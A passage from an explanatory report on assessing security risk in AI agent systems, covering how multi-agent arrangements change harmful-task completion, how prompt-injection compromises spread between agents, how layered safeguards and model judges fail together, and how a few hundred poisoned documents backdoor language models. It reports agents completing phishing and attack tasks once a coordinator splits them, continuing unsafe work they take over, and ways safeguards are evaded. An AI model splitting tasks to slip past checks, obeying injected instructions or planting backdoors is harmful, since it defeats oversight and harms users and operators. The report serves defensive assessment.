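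The two stages were dangerous only if the company had also set up the form in an unusual way that served no practical purpose, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27493*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. Even then, the visitor's formula could reach only limited data. Taking over the computer required a separate flaw in the barrier that confines formulas. The developers fixed the problem in versions released by February 2026.

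The flaw scored 9.5 out of 10 for severity under CVSS, with every kind of damage rated high. OSV's *GHSA-75g8-rv7v-32f7* (2026), an entry in an open-source vulnerability database, explains that the maintainers still rated it "high" instead of "critical" because the setup was unlikely, attackers would struggle to find it, and a takeover needed the second flaw.

### What each position can claim

Most of the combinations in these experiments caused no violation, and ordinary skills chosen at random even seemed to help, which gives some support to adding up component risks. But a product with many components can be likely to fail even if each pair rarely does. A ten-component product has 45 pairs. If each pair had a 1.5% chance of failing, the rate on Agent Security Bench, and failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 50%. A risk budget would need a substantial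 allowance for such failures, and a larger one for attackers who choose which components to combine.

Good evidence supports the whole-system position that approving components separately does not make their combination safe, and the three-way failures show that testing every pair isn't always enough either. The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that no assessment of the parts could have revealed the risk. Zhou and colleagues chose their pairs based on what each skill could do, before running any of them together, and those pairs succeeded more than five times as often as random ones. Assessors could therefore warn about many dangerous combinations in reports on individual components if they recorded what each component can read, change and send.

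Supporters of designed-in safety can note that the conflicts in Zheng and colleagues' list, like the n8n flaw, all happen when one part passes something to another without the restrictions that applied to it. Engineers can preserve those restrictions with labels, or check them before the agent acts. The guard is encouraging evidence that this works with little disruption to useful tasks. However, the people who designed the guard also designed the attack. They tested the guard only on recruiting tasks, and they didn't choose the additions in those tests to get past it.

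## Does the same model become riskier in a different arrangement?

The experiments with skills and updates changed what an agent had. In another kind of experiment, several copies of the same model do the same tasks, and only the way they divide the work changes. If a model's own test results determined how much risk it brings to a system, the division of work would make little difference to that risk.

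*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with 100 harmful requests for a web browser, 160 for writing code and 44 for a desktop computer. All came from a malicious user asking for things such as a phishing email or a program that floods a target with traffic. The researchers ran each set of requests with a single agent and with twelve multi-agent arrangements. They recorded whether the system refused, took some harmful steps or completed the task, and used harmless tasks to check that it was still useful.

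They separately varied the agents' roles, communication and memory. Roles determined who planned and who acted. For communication, agents could work through a central coordinator (a star), one after another in a fixed order (a chain), or by handing work freely to one another (a mesh). Memory determined how much agents could see of their own earlier reasoning and of each other's work.

Their main model was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 and is old by the standards of this field. The table gives the share of harmful tasks it completed in some of the arrangements:

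| Arrangement of GPT-4o agents | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator and one worker, step by step | 3% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Coordinator and two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists in a mesh | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

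On the browser tasks, splitting the work between two specialists raised the rate from 10% to 38%. When the coordinator instead gave a single worker one action at a time and took back control after each, the rate fell to 3%. But the same step-by-step arrangement raised the rate on the coding tasks from 9.4% to 25%.

Across all twelve arrangements and three sets of tasks, the multi-agent system did worse than the single agent in 27 comparisons, better in seven and the same in two. The fall from 10% to 3% is a difference of only seven tasks, so it could be partly chance, and 4.5% on the desktop set is only two tasks out of 44. The rise to 38% is far too large to be chance. Results on the harmless tasks gave no sign of this rise, since the two-specialist system completed 95% of them and the single agent 93%.

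More shared memory did not reliably help. On the coding tasks, letting all agents see each other's work raised the rate from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star but lowered it from 20.6% to 15% in the mesh.

### Nobody judges the whole task

Hagag and colleagues think dividing a task hides its purpose. In one of their examples, a user asks for an email that impersonates a supplier to obtain confidential project details. The single agent refuses. In the system with four specialists, the coordinator tells one specialist to fill in the address, then the subject, then the text, and tells another to click "send". Each specialist starts with a blank context and sees only its latest instruction, which looks like routine office work.

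The single agent refused 75% of the browser tasks at the planning stage, while a coordinator with two specialists refused only 40%. The specialists then refused another 2%. They saw only parts of each task, which explains why they rarely objected, but the coordinator saw the whole request. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the coordinator splits up the task without judging it, so no agent judges the whole. Having a coordinator can't be the full explanation, because a coordinator that handed a rough plan to one worker refused 94% of the tasks. The standing instructions also had to change with the roles, and their wording may account for part of the difference.

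The results for the other arrangements mostly fit the hidden-purpose explanation. In the browser mesh, where the agents could see the user's goal, the rate was only 7%. In the coding chain, successive agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested a program, so a harmful request could look like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. That chain completed 42.5% of requests and refused only 8% at the planning stage.

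A hidden purpose could also matter in prompt injection, which these experiments did not cover. An agent instructed only to email a contract can't tell whether the request originated with an employee or in a supplier's file.

*MESA* (2026) examined a different threat, in which an attacker corrupts a communication channel between agents. In a customer service task, the attack succeeded about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in a mesh, where agents had more chances to correct a false message. In a debate task, the attack succeeded 7% of the time on average. The customer service agents each held different facts, so one corrupted channel could mislead their supervisor, whereas the debaters all saw the same question.

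### Results for other models

Hagag and colleagues repeated the browser tests with five other models. The table again gives the share of harmful tasks completed:

| Model | Single agent | One worker, whole plan at once | One worker, step by step | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 0% | 2% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 23% | 11% | 40% |
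| Llama 70B | 27% | 34% | 31% | 42% |

The arrangement mattered most for the models that were already weakest alone. GPT-5.4 never completed more than 3% of the browser tasks or 1.2% of the coding tasks in any arrangement. Of the 44 desktop tasks, it completed five (11.4%) alone, seven (15.9%) with a single worker and three (6.8%) with four specialists, but these differences could be due to chance.

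Counting only completed tasks understates how much GPT-5.4's behavior varied between arrangements. Working alone, it took at least one harmful step in 3% of the browser tasks. When a coordinator gave a worker the whole plan at once, that figure rose to 28%, although the system rarely finished the task. When the coordinator delegated one step at a time, the figure was zero. A single harmful step in a browser can cause a loss. Developers have since replaced GPT-5.4 with stronger models, which may behave differently.

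### Removing the interaction and measuring again

A failure in a multi-agent system is not always caused by the interaction between its agents. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*, reviewed 197 works on multi-agent security in September. (The review is separate from the CSIRO one on critical infrastructure; "SoK" is a common label for reviews in computer security.) They sort effects into four classes, three of which depend on what happens when researchers remove the interaction and measure again:

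| Effect | Result of removing the interaction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure stays about the same | An agent obeys an instruction in a file, whether or not it works with others |
| Amplified | The failure is still possible but less likely or less serious | An agent that obeys the instruction also passes it to four others |
| Composition-induced | The failure disappears | One agent can read contracts, another can send email, and together they leak one |
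| Structurally multi-agent | The question no longer makes sense | Two agents that should check each other agree to approve everything |

To apply the test to a team of office agents, researchers would first measure how often an attack leaks a contract when all the agents are connected. They would then cut one connection, such as the one from the file reader to the email sender, and repeat the same attacks. Alternatively, they could give one agent the whole job and all the tools. They would also have to check that the changed system can still do harmless work, because a system that had stopped working would also leak nothing. For effects that require several agents, such as collusion, they would keep the agents together and change how they interact, for example by allowing or blocking private messages.

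Agents may also still interact after someone has tried to isolate them. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined software that runs agents in separate containers, which are meant to isolate programs from one another. In one popular package, the default settings put two containers on the same network, and the researchers could pass information between them. Disabling the receiving container's network blocked this. Evaluators may count agents as independent when such a connection links them.

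By this test, the effect of adding two specialists to GPT-4o in the browser counts as amplified, since the single agent already completed 10% of the tasks. GPT-5.4's results are harder to classify. It completed none of the 100 tasks alone, but its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, so a few failures in a team could be either amplified or composition-induced. None of the four classes covers interactions that lower risk, although Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these occur.

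Few evaluations make this comparison. The review identifies 44 works that mainly evaluate multi-agent security. Of these, 21 study failures that could also happen with a single agent, but only six of the 21 test a single agent for comparison. There are 36 works, some of them also among the 21, that study effects with no single-agent counterpart, and 12 of the 36 vary the relationship between agents. Studies without these comparisons can show that an attack works on a multi-agent system, but generally not how much the interaction contributed. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) offers free software for changing the communication pattern, memory, attack or defence while keeping everything else fixed, which should make such comparisons easier.

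### How a compromise spreads

An agent that follows an attacker's instruction may repeat it in a message, and the next agent may trust the message because it came from another agent in the same system. Shared files and memory can preserve the instruction after the conversation ends, so it can also reach agents that were not running at the time. Yang and colleagues point out that removing the original source does not remove these copies, and that researchers have studied how to recover from this spread much less than how it happens.

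Wu and colleagues measured how readily agents continue another agent's unsafe work. In each of 20 scenarios, an agent took over a task just before a step that would break the rules. Four model set-ups caused harm in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks and in 40% to 95% of the tasks they took over. The takeover rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than the rates when a user directly asked for the same harmful result, so a test of direct requests would have underestimated the risk. Each scenario ran only once in each condition, and the unsafe work came from a model modified to weaken its refusals. The experiment does not show how often such work arises naturally, or whether the second agent would pass it to a third.

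Whether a compromise keeps spreading depends on how many other agents each compromised agent compromises in turn. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, gives a simple formula:

R = k × p

Here k is the number of agents that read a compromised agent's messages, and p is the chance that a reader both follows the attacker's instruction and passes it on. If R is below 1, the spread dies out. One compromised agent then leads to an expected total, including itself, of:

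1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

Suppose p is 20% for a certain model:

| Readers of each agent's messages | R | Expected total compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 6 | 1.2 | No limit until clean agents run out |

The model is the same in every row. Above the threshold, a large outbreak is possible but not certain, because the first compromised agent may affect no others. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) expresses the threshold as a number of contacts. An idea tends to spread if each agent meets more than 1/p others, where 1/p is five in this example.

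A safer model may not compensate for a larger audience. If p falls to a tenth but ten times as many agents read each message, R stays the same. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* calculates that on a forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model it considered would cross the threshold with more than ten agents.

### The chance of passing it on

The value of p also depends on the arrangement. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied messages that persuade agents to adopt an idea and spread it. Agents that had saved the message in the file containing their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere. Agents with other work to do were less likely to spread it, often because that work distracted them. In another experiment, messages spread much less when the first agent could reach the others only through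 a go-between.

A network with many connections can protect against one threat and worsen another. Extra connections helped agents correct a false message in *MESA*, but they also give a self-spreading message more agents to reach.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune. They also found several attempts at spread on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, but no evidence that any was very successful. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

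The simple formula assumes that agents behave independently, that conditions stay stable and that plenty of clean agents remain. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that real groups of agents break these assumptions because they are finite, share underlying systems, have related passwords and permissions, and change as defenders respond. Agents that run on the same model may also share its blind spots.

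Assumptions about clean-up can matter as much as the model, and testing the model alone cannot provide the clean-up rate. *AgentWorm* (2026) projected a reproduction number of 21 to 32 for a self-spreading attack, assuming that each agent had five contacts per interaction cycle and that operators cleaned up only 5% of compromised agents per cycle. If they cleaned up half, the same formula would give about 1.6 to 2.4.

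### A measured outbreak

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) measured spread in simulated groups of 30 personal assistants. Each assistant had its own user and a private memory. The assistants could not message each other and were connected only by the files their users exchanged. Each simulation began with three poisoned files, and the researchers ran three simulations with each of four models.

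The attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants that used GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four models, and 90% to 100% of those that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B. Assistants that were compromised early went on to compromise an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others each, depending on the model. This average later fell below 1, as fewer clean assistants remained. The early averages are rough because they rest on 19 to 30 cases per model, and one assistant that compromised 19 others raised the highest average.

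The attack also spread unevenly, which averages don't show. About 53% of compromised assistants affected no others, while the 20% that spread the attack most caused 69% of the spread. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their simulation. But among assistants with similar amounts of work, 93% of the well-connected ones were compromised, compared with 92% of the others. Identical models were about equally vulnerable, but their positions determined how much damage they could pass on.

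The simulations gave the attacker several advantages. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model, which took 4,002 trial runs for GPT-5.6 Luna and 109 for GPT-OSS-120B. Nothing filtered what the assistants saved to memory, and the attack relied on their being allowed to send files to an outside service. A version without that service, tested on another model, faded faster. Compromised assistants left the attack out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first step and about 65% at the next two.

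### An error in either direction

Suppose malicious users send a company's browser agent 100 harmful requests a year, and each completed one costs £1,000. An assessor using the results for GPT-4o working alone would estimate a loss of £10,000. The actual loss would be £38,000 with two specialists and £3,000 with step-by-step delegation. The assessor can still add up expected losses, but only if they are measured in the arrangement the company uses.

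A standard surcharge for multi-agent systems would not fix this, because the effect of an arrangement depends on the model. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL had almost the same score alone on the browser tasks, 10% and 9%. When a coordinator gave one worker the whole plan at once, GPT-4o's rate fell to 5% and Qwen3-VL's rose to 23%. Adding the separate effects of changing the model and changing the arrangement would predict 10 − 1 − 5 = 4%. The interaction effect is therefore:

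23 − 9 − 5 + 10 = 19 percentage points

In OWASP's scoring system for agents, links to other agents can only raise a flaw's score. That is a reasonable precaution, but the score can't reflect an arrangement that makes a system safer. It also can't distinguish an agent whose output many others read from one whose output no others use, if both get the maximum rating for being connected. A company that splits its assistant into several agents therefore needs to test it again, even if it keeps the same model, tools and permissions.

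## Do safeguards fail independently?

The usual advice for protecting AI agents, repeated in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), is to stack several independent safeguards so that each covers the failures of the others. Engineers call this defence in depth. They often estimate its value by multiplying the layers' miss rates, where a miss rate is the share of attacks that a layer fails to stop. This calculation is correct only if the layers fail independently, whereas expected losses can be added even when they depend on one another. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda, lists as a key unanswered question whether the layers around agents come close enough to independence.

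### Multiplying miss rates

In the earlier example, the office assistant's input filter and its model each fail on one malicious document in ten, so 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of documents defeat both if the failures are independent. For any two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the joint miss rate is:

p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the layers' misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same documents. When both miss rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09:

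| φ | Both layers miss | Chance that the model obeys a document the filter missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that two layers that miss 10% and 5% of cases will both miss 0.5% of cases if their failures are independent, but could both miss as much as 5%. Testing each layer separately gives little indication of where in this range a pair falls.

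The uncertainty about how often all the safeguards fail together grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated, because nine of the protections then add nothing to the first.

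Even a fairly rare shared weakness can make the calculation wrong. Suppose one malicious document in fifty fools every layer for the same reason, perhaps because the layers share a base model. Ten layers would then still miss at least 2% of malicious documents, however well they stop the rest. *SAGE* (2026), a design for guardrails around generative AI, contains the more general result that extra layers cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below the probability of the common cause.

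### Programs written separately

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models had safeguards. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and the versions vote on each output. This works very well if the versions fail on different inputs.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to separately write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and found that the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

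In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in June with AI coding agents in place of the programmers. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case entry test that Knight and Leveson had used. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The excess was larger within a single language. Two or more of the 13 Pascal programs failed together 419 times, compared with about three expected.

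Most of the failures came from one geometry mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many did so by calculating the circle through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. Of 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. An ambiguous passage about angles in the specification caused some of the other failures.

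Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, while groups of three that decided by majority failed on an average of 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. But much of the benefit came from good programs outvoting bad ones, so this is weaker evidence for diversity than it seems. Twenty-seven of the programs were perfect on the test. A group with two perfect members always produces a correct majority, and 10,296 of the possible groups had at least two.

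The experiment used only one specification, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Using different models made the failures more diverse, but the programs still failed on the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

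### Models checking models

Many safeguards are themselves language models that judge a text or an action, so shared errors between models matter directly for security. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a panel of nine models on 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

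9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, although independence predicts less than one such item.

Voting cannot correct an error that most of the models share. On a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote cannot pick out a correct answer that only a few models give.

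Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a large group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that pair-based estimates of shared failure were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended mathematics, programming and science questions. The models almost never all got the same multiple-choice question wrong, even when the same science questions were used in both formats. An assessor should therefore test safeguards on the kind of decision they will make in use.

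Buying models from different suppliers helps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the sizes of their errors, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These correlations can't go into the formula for missed attacks because they measure forecasting errors, but they show that models from three suppliers can be wrong by similar amounts on the same questions.

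Gorbett and colleagues tested how much combining models from different families reduces shared errors, using 15 open models from five families. They attached simple classifiers to the models' internal states and recorded how often two models both accepted a false claim. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But pairs from different families both accepted a false claim only slightly less often than pairs from the same family (8.9% versus 9.8%), and with another type of classifier they did so slightly more often (8.9% versus 8.4%).

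The formula explains why so little changed. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. Cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each checker's own rate to 15% reduces that share to 6.8%. A company that swaps an accurate checker for a less accurate one from another supplier could easily end up letting more false claims through.

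Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, both are wrong about one of them. Counting these cases gives a minimum for shared error, but it misses the more worrying cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

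### Rules and judges in front of an agent

A company can also check each action an agent proposes just before the agent carries it out. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026), Yang tested five such checks. One was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of the action. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each judge saw the action without its human-written description, which often gave the threat away, and chose to allow the action, warn, block it or refer it to a person.

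The data were 1,119 labelled actions from three collections: 300 that the developers had used to tune the rules, 630 that they wrote later, and 189 about cloud systems and software supply chains, which the rules did not target. The correct response was to block 560 of the actions, and Yang calculated the miss rates on those:

| Pair of layers | Separate miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
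|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Multiplying the individual miss rates predicted the combined miss rate well for the rules and a judge, but was off by a factor of almost five for the two judges. Adding Sonnet to Haiku and Opus only reduced the number of actions that every judge missed from 29 to 26. If the three had failed independently, they would all have missed about one action.

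Yang also converted each result into the number of independent layers that would give the same protection. Two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge to 1.9 to 2.1, if actions referred to a person count as missed. Changing supplier made no clear difference. Yang later paired a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek with each of the other judges, and these pairs were equivalent to about 1.3 layers.

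A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the stack. An upgrade to the rules cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. But the upgrade added nothing to a stack that already had three judges, because the judges had caught every additional action that the upgraded rules caught.

A model's miss rate also depends on how evaluators count the actions it refers to a person. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if reviewers stop all 47 and 9.8% if they stop none. Yang found that switching between these two ways of counting reversed five of the study's conclusions. A company without enough staff to review the referrals should use the higher figure.

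The good result for rules warrants some caution because Yang developed the software they come from, and the developers had used the 630 actions to find gaps and add rules. On the cloud collection, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges on the main data but concludes that there are too few data to establish independence. Nobody in the study was trying to defeat the checks, and attackers who study them could evade them more often.

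### Seven safeguards around one model

Yang's results for pairs of judges resemble an earlier measurement of seven safeguards that protect a single language model from harmful requests. According to Yang, the first version of that study, from August, found positive correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 in all fifteen pairs of safeguards it could measure. But almost all the association disappeared once the researchers grouped the inputs by difficulty.

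A revised version, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), adds a useful control. An automated attacker pursued 100 harmful goals, such as obtaining dangerous instructions, against each safeguard separately. As the control, Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attacker repeatedly against the model with no safeguard. Successes in pairs of these control runs had an average correlation of 0.62 because the attacker kept succeeding with the same goals. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that level.

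Among the pairs that did not include the strongest safeguard, the average correlation was 0.585. It fell by 71%, to 0.171, after Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each goal succeeded against the unprotected model. On a second model that was harder to attack, the same adjustment lowered the correlation by only 34%. Both models are small and date from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to current products.

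These correlations show whether the same goals are vulnerable, not whether two safeguards would miss the same text, because the attacker could adjust the wording for each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked assembled stacks as well. The strongest safeguard alone cut the success rate from 74% to 3%, which left too little to compare, so the most informative test leaves it out:

| Estimate for the other six safeguards | Attacks that succeed |
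|---|---|
| Multiplying the six separate success rates | 14% |
| Counting goals that succeeded against every safeguard separately | 47% |
| Attacking the assembled stack | 57% |
| Best of the six alone | 65% |

Multiplying the safeguards' individual failure rates would have made the stack look four times as safe as it was. Even counting their shared failures overestimated its safety, which suggests that the safeguards worked differently once combined.

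### Why difficulty still matters

An input that is hard for everyone can produce a correlation between safeguards that have nothing else in common. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 malicious documents, of which 200 are hard to recognise. The filter and the model are equally good and fail independently within each group:

| | Hard documents | Easy documents | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
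| Missed by each layer | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Missed by both | 18 | 2 | 20 |

Multiplying the overall miss rates predicts ten joint misses, but there are twenty. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published the general version of this argument in 1985, a year before Knight and Leveson's experiment. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI systems that write, defend and test software. If b and t are the chances that two layers fail on a particular input, then over all inputs:

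average of (b × t) = (average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. In the example, it is 1 percentage point, which raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 2%.

A company suffers the same twenty leaks whether the two layers share a flaw or some documents are simply hard for both. Grouping the documents by difficulty explains the leaks but doesn't prevent any. It also shows that the overall leak rate depends on the mix of attacks. If somebody sent only hard documents, 9% would get past both layers instead of 2%.

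The cause matters when the company chooses a remedy. If the filter and the model share a flaw because they come from the same base model, replacing one of them could help a lot. If the attacks in the documents are hard for any model to recognise, a replacement of similar ability won't help much. The company would do better to add a check that doesn't depend on recognising the attack, or to restrict what the assistant can do after reading an outsider's file.

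Shared flaws and difficult actions are hard to tell apart as causes of joint misses. Yang scored an action as difficult if the layers outside the pair had missed it. But if several judges share a blind spot, an action that falls into it will also score as difficult, so some of the measured difficulty can be a shared flaw. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which layers supplied the score and how Yang counted referrals. Alotaibi and Ahmed avoid part of this problem by measuring difficulty with no safeguard present. The finding that most of the correlation "vanished" is thus good evidence against assuming a shared mechanism, but it is not evidence that the safeguards protect independently.

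### Safeguards that change one another

The formula for joint misses takes each layer's miss rate as fixed, but adding one safeguard can change how well another works. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, May 2026) presents software for testing this on image classifiers. The researchers surveyed 35 published defences, got 11 working in their system and ran more than 700 combinations. The defences had different aims, such as resisting doctored images, protecting the privacy of training data and proving who owns a model.

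Of the 15 pairs of defences compared with earlier research, eight conflicted, meaning that at least one measure of performance got worse by more than 2%. For example, training a classifier to resist doctored images weakened the hidden watermark that identifies its owner. In other pairs, the defences strengthened each other. When a filter removed suspicious images from the data before this training, both defences scored more than 5% better than they did alone. A different defence against poisoned data, which modifies the model after training, conflicted with training to resist doctored images.

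The order of the steps could matter too. When both the data filter and the watermark came before training, swapping their order changed watermark detection by more than 5%. Such effects are hard to predict. An earlier method for predicting conflicts without experiments wrongly predicted that resistance training and the later repair would not conflict. Sharma and colleagues used a single image dataset and one small network, so their results show that conflicts happen but not how common they are in larger systems.

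Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards for language models on 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and found that the safeguards interfered with one another. The unprotected model refused eight requests. When the seven safeguards ran separately, 60 requests were refused by at least one of them. The combined safeguards refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. Some safeguards alter the text or the model's instructions, so later ones receive different input than they did in their separate tests.

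Sometimes one safeguard disables another. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for agents' memories, the researchers wrapped four defences around one another and found that one could no longer reach the memory it was supposed to sort. It crashed on every question, so they noticed the problem and fixed it before the main experiment. They warn that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result.

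### Choosing a second layer

As Alotaibi and Ahmed emphasise, correlated layers still reduce risk whenever a new layer blocks something the existing one lets through, without weakening the existing one. Suppose a company receives 100 malicious documents a year and loses £1,000 each time one succeeds. With one layer that misses 10%, its expected loss is £10,000. A second layer that also misses 10% saves £9,000 if it is independent, £6,300 if φ is 0.3 and £2,250 if φ is 0.75. At £5,000 a year, the second layer is worth buying in the first two cases but not in the third.

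A weak layer can be worth more than a strong one if it fails on different inputs. If the company chose a layer that misses 30% of attacks independently of the first, the joint miss rate would be 3%, compared with 7.75% for a layer that misses only 10% but whose misses have a correlation of 0.75 with the first layer's. Dung and Mai draw the same conclusion for AI safety research, often favouring techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail alongside the rest. But even a fully independent layer with the rules' 52.9% miss rate on cloud actions would let through about half of the attacks that the other layer missed.

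Buyers can use Ghanem's list of what models can share to check for more than a different supplier name. Two suppliers may train on much the same public text and code, and one may have built its model from the other's. A company may also run both models in the same harness, with the same prompts and documents. Switching to a different type of check usually changes more than switching suppliers. A rule that forbids emails to unknown addresses doesn't depend on whether a model recognises an attack. The labels in FIDES can fail if somebody labels a document wrongly, but not because the document is persuasive. Yang did not test controls of this kind, so the correlation between their failures and those of model-based judges has yet to be measured.

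In principle, layers can miss fewer attacks together than they would if they failed independently. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately different development methods can make the covariance negative. Suppose half of the malicious documents are long and half are short. One layer misses 18% of the long ones and 2% of the short ones, and the other does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.36%. To achieve this, a company must choose the second layer for its performance on the attacks that the first one misses, but the single miss rate usually reported for each product doesn't provide that information.

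## Do thresholds and adapting attackers make risk jump?

A safeguard's miss rate describes how it performed against particular attacks, sent a particular number of times. Attackers can send more attacks or better ones, and people who warn that AI risk can "jump" may mean either. Risk can be non-linear without being adaptive, and the reverse is also possible. For example, an attack that spreads between agents has a threshold even if nobody changes the message.

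### How many poisoned documents are enough

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker who plants documents there may be able to give a model a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Researchers used to measure the number of documents an attacker needed as a share of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning them seemed to require more documents and looked less practical.

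Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained the trigger followed by gibberish, so a poisoned model would write nonsense after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

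The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every size:

| Model | Standard amount of training text | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens (word fragments) | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

An attacker needed only 250 documents to poison the larger model, the same number that worked on the smaller one. An assessor who had studied only the smaller model, and assumed that the poisoned share of the training data mattered, would have expected the larger one to require 250 × 260 ÷ 12, or about 5,400 documents. Some earlier research assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data, which for the larger model would be about 155,000 documents at the average length of these poisoned documents, 1,680 tokens.

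Safety limits set as a percentage of the training data have the same problem. Suppose a developer accepts training data if no more than 0.001% of it is poisoned. That limit allows about 71 poisoned documents for the smaller model, fewer than the 100 with which the attack failed, and about 1,550 for the larger model, about six times as many as the attack needs.

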